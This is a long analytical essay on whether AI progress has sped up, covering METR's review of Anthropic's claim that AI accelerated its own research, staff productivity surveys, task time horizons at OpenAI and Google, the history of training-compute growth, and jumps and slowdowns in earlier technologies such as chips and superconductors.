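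METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It based this estimate on interviews, surveys and confidential data, and did not measure the share directly. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, even though they could see the unredacted evidence.

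The causes of the faster growth also seem to have changed over the year. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. This is hard to reconcile with a constant growth rate since October 2025. Suppose that AI and other factors each contributed half of the extra growth at first, and that AI contributed 80% a year later. For the total to stay at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's contribution would have had to rise from 0.45 to 0.72 while that of the other factors fell from 0.45 to 0.18. That could happen if, for example, the benefits of a research breakthrough ran out as AI became more useful. It is at least as plausible that growth kept speeding up during the year and that the 1.9 is an average of slower growth at the start and faster growth at the end. METR sees signs that some growth rates have risen further recently,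 and lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. METR heard that fully autonomous contributions were still a small part of the speed-up, though there were signs that they would soon become a larger one.

### What a twelvefold gain in productivity implies

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, they estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. According to the Indian Express, this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview in April was about fourfold.

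METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions and had little reason to think carefully about the number. The poll on Mythos Preview was voluntary and drew 130 responses. It offered a fixed set of options and an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced the answers. Anthropic warned that quick reactions would not yield reliable figures, partly because employees now do different work. Someone who uses AI to write ten analyses they would otherwise have skipped may feel ten times as productive, even if only one was worth doing. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May to a staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report, including its small sample and the way it framed the question. METR also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

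Even an accurate figure would not mean that the company's models were improving 12 times as fast. Training runs still take time, and researchers still have to wait for compute. In the simple model that Cotra uses, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour. If better algorithms and more compute normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

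overall speed-up = (1 + √L) / 2

Here L is the factor by which researchers' productivity has risen. Anthropic was more pessimistic at the time of Mythos Preview, when it thought that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. Replacing the square root with a power of 0.3 gives roughly that result. The two versions convert the staff's answers as follows:

| Productivity reported by staff | Speed-up with the square root | Speed-up if 40-fold is needed for a doubling |
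|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Mythos Preview) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| About 6-fold (Mythos 5) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12-fold (October 2026) | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The last row is consistent with METR's estimate. METR says the interviews and surveys fit a doubling caused by AI, but they would fit many other results too. If the true productivity gain in October were only fourfold, the speed-up would still be between 1.3 and 1.5, so the survey does little to show whether the pace of progress has doubled or risen by a third.

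The amount of code that staff produce is a more objective measure, but it has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but AI-written code may well be longer. Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. Under the square-root formula, doubling productivity makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

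### Reasons the estimate may be wrong

METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because the AECI mostly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified tasks. It also found some evidence that the estimate may be too low, since growth in the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

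The slow baseline may matter more for a claim about trend breaks. If Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, a return to a normal rate would look like an acceleration. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, but it loses this advantage once it reaches the frontier.

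Two figures from outside Anthropic support this concern. METR's slope ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only about 1.17 times as fast as Epoch AI's public index has risen since late 2024. These comparisons use different models and periods, and other companies may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is. But if AI had doubled the pace of research across the industry, both ratios should be higher.

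Growth across a whole industry can also speed up without any company speeding up, because faster-growing companies become a larger part of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, the combined growth of leading AI companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. The frontier of a capability index can speed up for the same reason if a fast-improving company overtakes a slower leader. This cannot explain METR's 1.9, which comes from Anthropic's models alone, but it means that a faster public frontier does not prove that research has sped up within each company.

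Readers cannot evaluate most of these points themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what the redacted text contained. It describes much of this evidence as open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to interpret it.

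Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety argument, but redacting the details also protects Anthropic's competitive position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

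### Anthropic's own estimates and the early-warning threshold

Anthropic's public estimates were mostly lower than METR's. According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered February to July, AI had significantly sped up AI research at the company, but not yet by a factor of 2. That speedup is relative to the pace of research without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's figure of 1.9 is for the growth of capabilities relative to an earlier period, so the two estimates can differ even if both are right.

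METR also read a private version of the Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's criticism that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

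Anthropic published two more estimates in the following months. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so it could have been 2 or higher. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports.

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, so it matters whether the factor is just above or just below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

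This disagreement is small, because estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same when the true value could be 1.3 or 3, and the threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It matters more that Anthropic's evidence could not show that the threshold was still some way off. Its tests of research skills could no longer help show this because its models were near the maximum score on the best of them, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before.

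McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

### Everyday research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also record how often AI succeeds at the tasks their researchers actually give it. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates by task length for each month from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI extended its series in November using a revised method.

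The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to estimate 80% time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam then estimated the horizons of the same companies' models on METR's tasks, using the rule that a five-point gain on the ECI doubles the 80% horizon. These benchmark horizons were about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long as the real ones.

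Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but a researcher who knows the company's code and the problem can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. The benchmark figures are also uncertain, because Naam inferred them from a general index. The longest 80% horizon among the METR results that Metavert lists is 3.1 hours, for an early version of Mythos Preview.

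Failures unrelated to a model's ability widen the gap further. Researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools it uses sometimes break. Suppose this ruins 15% of attempts, regardless of task length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the AI would have to succeed on 94% of the remaining attempts, which it could do only on much easier tasks. With an S-shaped curve as steep as METR's, the measured 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for such failures, and says that uncertainty about how much to adjust it does not change the overall conclusions.

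None of these explanations alone would slow the horizon's growth. If experts are always ten times as fast as other programmers, or if tools always break in 15% of attempts, the horizon is shorter by a constant factor, but its doubling time stays the same. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts, so the gap between benchmarks and real work widened.

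This part of Naam's argument bears most directly on trend breaks, but its evidence is thin. At METR's rate of one doubling every 129 days, the horizon should have grown by a factor of about 1.9 between June and October. A single missing doubling is within the error that METR reports for one model, and the mix of tasks in the real-work data also changes. As AI improves, researchers may stop giving it easy 15-minute tasks and try harder ones that would take them just as long. Its success rate at that length could then stay flat while its ability rose. The bias could also go the other way if researchers learned which tasks AI does well and stopped giving it the rest. A company could check for this by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

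Naam's findings and METR's do not directly contradict each other. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks, while Naam examined the length of tasks that other companies' models can reliably complete in ordinary work. AI can speed up research without completing long tasks alone. If it writes the code for an experiment in several short steps and a researcher checks each one, an idea that used to take two days to test may take an afternoon, even though every step is under 16 minutes. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about using AI mainly as an assistant.

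The two do conflict if someone uses the AECI to predict how soon AI will do long research projects by itself. If the old relation between the index and the time horizon still holds, doubling the index's growth rate should halve the horizon's doubling time, but there is no sign in OpenAI's data that horizons in real work have started doubling faster. METR's assessment supports a speed-up at one company on tasks that are easy to grade, likely by a factor of 1.3 to 3. For everyday research, the available figures cover too few months to establish a break in either direction.

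A company could provide better evidence by publishing both kinds of measurement for the same models. OpenAI has come closest, publishing an internal capability index and success rates by task length. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable data on its own research tasks, which would show whether its models' faster improvement on benchmarks extends to its researchers' everyday work.

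## Breaks in the growth of training compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Over longer periods, though, analysts have found both speed-ups and slowdowns in the growth of training compute. Estimates of it go back to the 1950s, much further than any index of AI capability.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known estimate, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from DeepMind released in 2017. When OpenAI added older systems, it found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, in line with Moore's law (the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). The slope ratio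 between the later and earlier periods is therefore about 7.

OpenAI attributed most of the growth since 2012 to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years, although cost would eventually limit it.

The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Continuing the trend would have required roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 used, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

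A disputed estimate of the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, could have changed this result. A reader pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov's figure was 2 × 10²³, and another reader corrected that to 6 × 10²². The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, a difference of more than five doublings, and few measures of progress have errors this large in a single data point. Lyzhov's argument for a low figure is better because it uses DeepMind's later journal paper, while the high estimate assumes that DeepMind trained each of 600 agents for the full two weeks.

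Growth at the old rate would soon have become unaffordable anyway. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated in *AI and Compute* that it would become unsustainable before 2030 even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years.

### Three eras and the AlphaGo problem

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates for 123 notable systems and divided the history differently:

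| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |

The speed-up around 2010, when deep learning took off, is a slope change with no visible jump. Growth became about 3.7 times as fast. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead changes its doubling time by only 0.1 months. The ratio is about half of OpenAI's, mainly because Sevilla and colleagues used data up to 2022. When they restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months.

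The break in late 2015 would be a level shift if large-scale systems form a separate group. AlphaGo and a few other projects at large companies used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend implied, while the compute used by ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a numerical cut-off that reproduced their selection. Lower cut-offs made little difference to the doubling time, but any cut-off assumes that there are two groups. If all the systems belong to one group, the doubling time lengthened from 3.7 months before December 2017 to 4.5 months afterwards, a mild slowdown with no jump. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two groups, partly because company budgets rose so sharply, but acknowledge that the data can be interpreted in other ways.

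A comparison of three systems shows how much the apparent break in training compute growth depends on AlphaGo Zero. From AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, compute doubled 18 times, or every 3.4 months. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 in May 2020, it grew 1.5-fold, which implies a doubling time of more than four years. Without AlphaGo Zero, only the interval from AlexNet to GPT-3 remains, with an average doubling time of 4.9 months, and a single interval cannot show a break.

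Growth still appears to slow considerably when AlphaGo Zero is left out, though including it makes growth appear to nearly stop. With Google's translation system of September 2016 as the middle point, and using OpenAI's rough estimate of its compute, the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to about 8.

Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem when they looked only at models that set a record for compute. The doubling time was 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, and 7.5 months afterwards if they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With both included, the later doubling time is 8.5 months in their table but a year in their text. The slope ratio is therefore 0.96, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on whether the two systems are included and, if they are, which of the paper's figures is right.

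### Which models count as the frontier

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 systems. It recommended summarising recent growth as four to five times a year, a doubling every five to six months. Whether its data contain a break depends on which models enter the fit:

| Models | Growth a year, whole period | Break | Growth a year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1-fold | None reliable | – |
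| Top 10 by compute at release, since 2010 | 5.3-fold | Slowdown in early 2018 | 3.3-fold |
| The same without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 5.3-fold | Slowdown in early 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | 10-fold | Slowdown in mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |

Epoch AI prefers to exclude the two AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Without them, the slowdown is smaller but still present. Allowing the slope to change lowered the BIC by 38 points with the AlphaGo systems and by 21 without them. The data favoured a break of some kind whether Epoch AI counted as few as 5 models as the frontier or as many as 20. If the old rate is the 6.9-fold annual growth up to mid-2020, the slope ratio was about 0.6 with the AlphaGo systems and 0.7 without them.

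Changing the definition of a large-scale model can matter even more than the outliers. The group's 2022 study counted a model as large-scale if its compute was far above the average for its time. Applied to the newer data, that rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, compared with 5.3-fold for the top 10. A forecaster who took the first figure from an old study and the second from a new one would see a speed-up caused entirely by the change in definition.

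Lohn also found slower growth after about 2017, and *Summary of Scaling AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes the same change. But Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so the finding comes from applying a second method to the same evidence.

Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could expand them quickly. In this account, growth slowed at around 10²² operations, when experiments began to need large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, though something similar seems to have happened with language models, whose training compute grew very fast from a low base until they caught up with the largest models of other kinds, then grew more slowly.

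The slower rate has predicted the training compute of later models well. Training GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Fourfold annual growth would bring that to 1 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. At OpenAI's old rate, compute would have doubled ten times in those 34 months and reached 3 × 10²⁶, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate.

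### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue this pattern. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the later stages, known as post-training. In 2024 they found ways to get much more out of post-training, largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the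 same performance. In its example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

The new methods let OpenAI build a better model with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Larger models make post-training experiments slower and more expensive, good training tasks take a while to design, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

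This kind of saving does not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and further growth would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025 on Epoch AI's estimates, and much of it went to experiments. The compute for a final training run can therefore fall while the developer's total R&D compute grows rapidly. The boundary between a model's training compute and other R&D compute is also blurring, because a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should then count toward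 the small one's.

Growth in frontier training compute slowed sharply after GPT-4 if the frontier means the best-performing models, but not if it means the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, which implies a doubling time of at least 19 months. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

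There is less evidence for 2026 because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train closed models. The largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At fivefold annual growth, the record would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. A closed model may have reached that level, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether one has.

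### Chips, money and time

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending.

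Growth in the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since then, a slope ratio of 0.5. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for a new generation of chips.

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was then using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need all of it within four to five years. Research would be constrained earlier, because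 serving customers takes a growing share of compute. Inference (running finished models) used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024.

Developers have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of compute growth since 2020 to longer runs, which have been lengthening 1.4-fold a year. It argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely, partly because a model could be out of date before it was finished. If run times stopped increasing and nothing else changed, the growth rate of compute would fall by about a third based on the first estimate, or by about a fifth based on the 1.4-fold figure. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

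Money is probably not the immediate constraint, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which cites Anthropic's success in arranging large amounts of infrastructure. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that pace would raise its annual rate of spending from $40 billion to $640 billion. Finances are also tightening at the large cloud companies that supply much of this compute. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

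If spending stopped growing, training compute would still rise as chips improved, but only by a factor of 1.49 a year. At that rate it would double every 1.7 years, about the pace before 2010.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

The calculation at the start, which used Ho and colleagues' equation, suggested that halving compute growth would reduce capability growth by only about a fifth. It assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) drops that assumption and finds a much larger effect.

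In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too quickly relative to the growth in compute, this ratio falls and their progress slows, and if they improve too slowly, the ratio rises and their progress speeds up. Their growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

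Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, which gives:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. They argue that γ has been constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. An increase from five hours to 167 hours, or a month of work, requires about five doublings and would take nearly six years instead of three.

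In the version of the model that includes human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the version without them.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variance, or 95% after adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families, they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

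Their forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press in 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on a simple extrapolation. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. If γ declines as models get larger, as the flattening might suggest, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

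The dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours in April 2026, a little over three doublings short of a month. Even if horizons had immediately slowed to a doubling every fourteen months, they would reach a month in early 2030, or in 2031 starting from the low end of the estimate's interval. The proportional relationship could still hold from a higher starting point, but it is hard to reconcile with the speed-up. Horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as over the full period, and Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index rose 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If the relationship were proportional, growth in R&D compute would have sped up by similar factors. But training compute grew at a steady fivefold a year, and OpenAI's spending on R&D compute less than doubled between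 2024 and 2025.

New methods evidently raised capability faster than compute growth alone would have, and the model does not account for such breakthroughs. It also omits the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer a question. Its largest assumption is that compute, not labour, limits experiments, which rules out a research feedback loop strong enough to offset a slowdown in compute. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder outcome, in which limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat but more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. No one has been able to test either view, because the slowdown around 2018 came before the first model in METR's series, and R&D compute has grown quickly ever since.

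### More slowdowns, but a larger speed-up

Six claimed breaks stand out in these records:

| Date | Series | Direction | Slope ratio | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Notable systems | Up | 3.7 | Exact date |
| Late 2015 | Largest systems | Up (level shift) | – | Researchers chose the group by eye |
| About 2018 | Top 10 by compute | Down | 0.6–0.7 | Size depends on the AlphaGo systems |
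| Mid-2020 | Top 10 language models | Down | Below 0.7 | Language models had been catching up |
| After March 2023 | Best-performing models | Down | Below 0.3 | Largest models did not slow |
| About 2024 | AI chips sold | Down | 0.5 | Followed an unusual surge |

Four of the six breaks are slowdowns, which is very weak evidence that breaks tend to slow growth. If breaks were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 69% chance of six independent breaks splitting at least as unevenly as four to two. These six are also not independent, because the AlphaGo systems help to create both the jump of 2015 and the slowdown of 2018, and many of the top language models are also in the overall top 10. The last two rows measure something other than the size of the largest training runs. A strict count would include only one speed-up, in about 2010, and one slowdown, in about 2018.

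By size, the record leans upward. Multiplying the ratios of those two breaks gives a growth rate still more than twice that before 2010.

The order of the two breaks may be more informative than their number. Training compute can grow faster than chips improve only while developers keep spending more, using a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer. None of these can continue indefinitely, so a speed-up that depends on them must eventually be followed by a slowdown. It is unclear from this argument when that slowdown will come, and fivefold annual growth has already lasted since 2020.

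## Breaks in the progress of earlier technologies

The history of training compute contains one clear speed-up and one clear slowdown, too few to show which is more common. Older technologies offer longer records and many more cases. The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers often chose technologies because they had improved suddenly or steadily, which makes slowdowns easy to miss.

### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

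From at least 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the history of technology, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

The group extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace then judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, since a large gap means little if the trend was noisy or had few data points. Ten events passed this test and brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Five more passed and brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 brought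 at least ten years of progress but failed the test.

Even so, progress was mostly gradual. In an average trend, the ten largest events and others like them contributed only 14% of total progress. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. In an extreme case, the intensity of the brightest artificial light had been improving by about 0.5% a year, but after a jump in 1943 it improved by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, a slope ratio of about 130. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a jump in level is a sign that the growth rate may have changed too.

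Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how a small jump can lead to a much faster trend. The first, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years, physicists slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures, and they took a theory from 1957 to mean that about 30 kelvin was the limit. In 1986, researchers made the surprising discovery of a ceramic that reached roughly that temperature. It was only modestly ahead of the trend, but it belonged to a new family of materials, and a year later another member of the family worked at over 90 kelvin. At the average pace since 1911, that step would have taken about 170 years. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

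Sparse data can also make a slope change look like a jump. Suppose a technology has been improving 1% a year, switches to 10% a year, and sets its next record 12 years later. The new record will be about a century ahead of the old trend, even though there was no jump. This could explain part of the overlap that Grace found.

### Why the study cannot show an upward lean

AI Impacts searched for upward jumps, mostly where people expected to find them. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a large, clear jump (32%) as at best an upper limit for technologies in general. The study did not count slowdowns, so it cannot show whether they are rarer or smaller than speed-ups.

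Progress in some earlier technologies slowed dramatically after a large jump. Beginning with the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

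The *Great Eastern* was also much less surprising on a different curve. Grace had no full series for the largest ships and used British warships instead. Their size had been growing along something like a hyperbola that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Measured this way, the data contain no upward break, but a very large downward one when ship size fell below the hyperbola.

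When several technologies compete for a record, progress can speed up because a fast-improving technology overtakes a slower leader, as can happen with companies at the AI frontier. This biases records towards acceleration, because a slowdown has to come from within the leading technology. A new technology may also need to cross a threshold before it can compete. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly across without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. A forecaster who had tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have expected the jump in the record.

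### Computer chips sped up, then slowed

Economists have followed computer chips continuously for decades, so their data can show both speedups and slowdowns. Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a node. A new node traditionally makes the smallest feature 30% narrower, which halves the area of each transistor and doubles the number that fit on the same area of silicon. The time between nodes is therefore roughly the doubling time of transistor density. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020), it was about three years until the mid-1990s and two years from then until 2014. Intel's next node took nearly five years.

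The speed-up of the 1990s came partly from better coordination. An American industry consortium drew up a shared roadmap so that the suppliers of machines, materials and software would have their parts of each node ready at the same time. Intel was also about three years behind the leading memory-chip makers in 1991 and caught up in 1997, so part of its faster pace came from closing that gap rather than from faster progress at the frontier.

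Growth in processor performance slowed well before growth in transistor density did. Smaller transistors had allowed processors to run at higher clock speeds, but by about 2004 the chips produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores cannot make the program more than ten times as fast.

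Flamm's figures imply these slope ratios:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, mid-1990s | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 2 years | 1.5 |
| Transistor density at Intel, after 2014 | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling in nearly 5 years | 0.4 |
| Processor speed on integer tests, about 2000 | 58% a year | 33–34% a year | 0.6 |
| Processor speed on integer tests, about 2005 | 33–34% a year | 17% a year | 0.5 |

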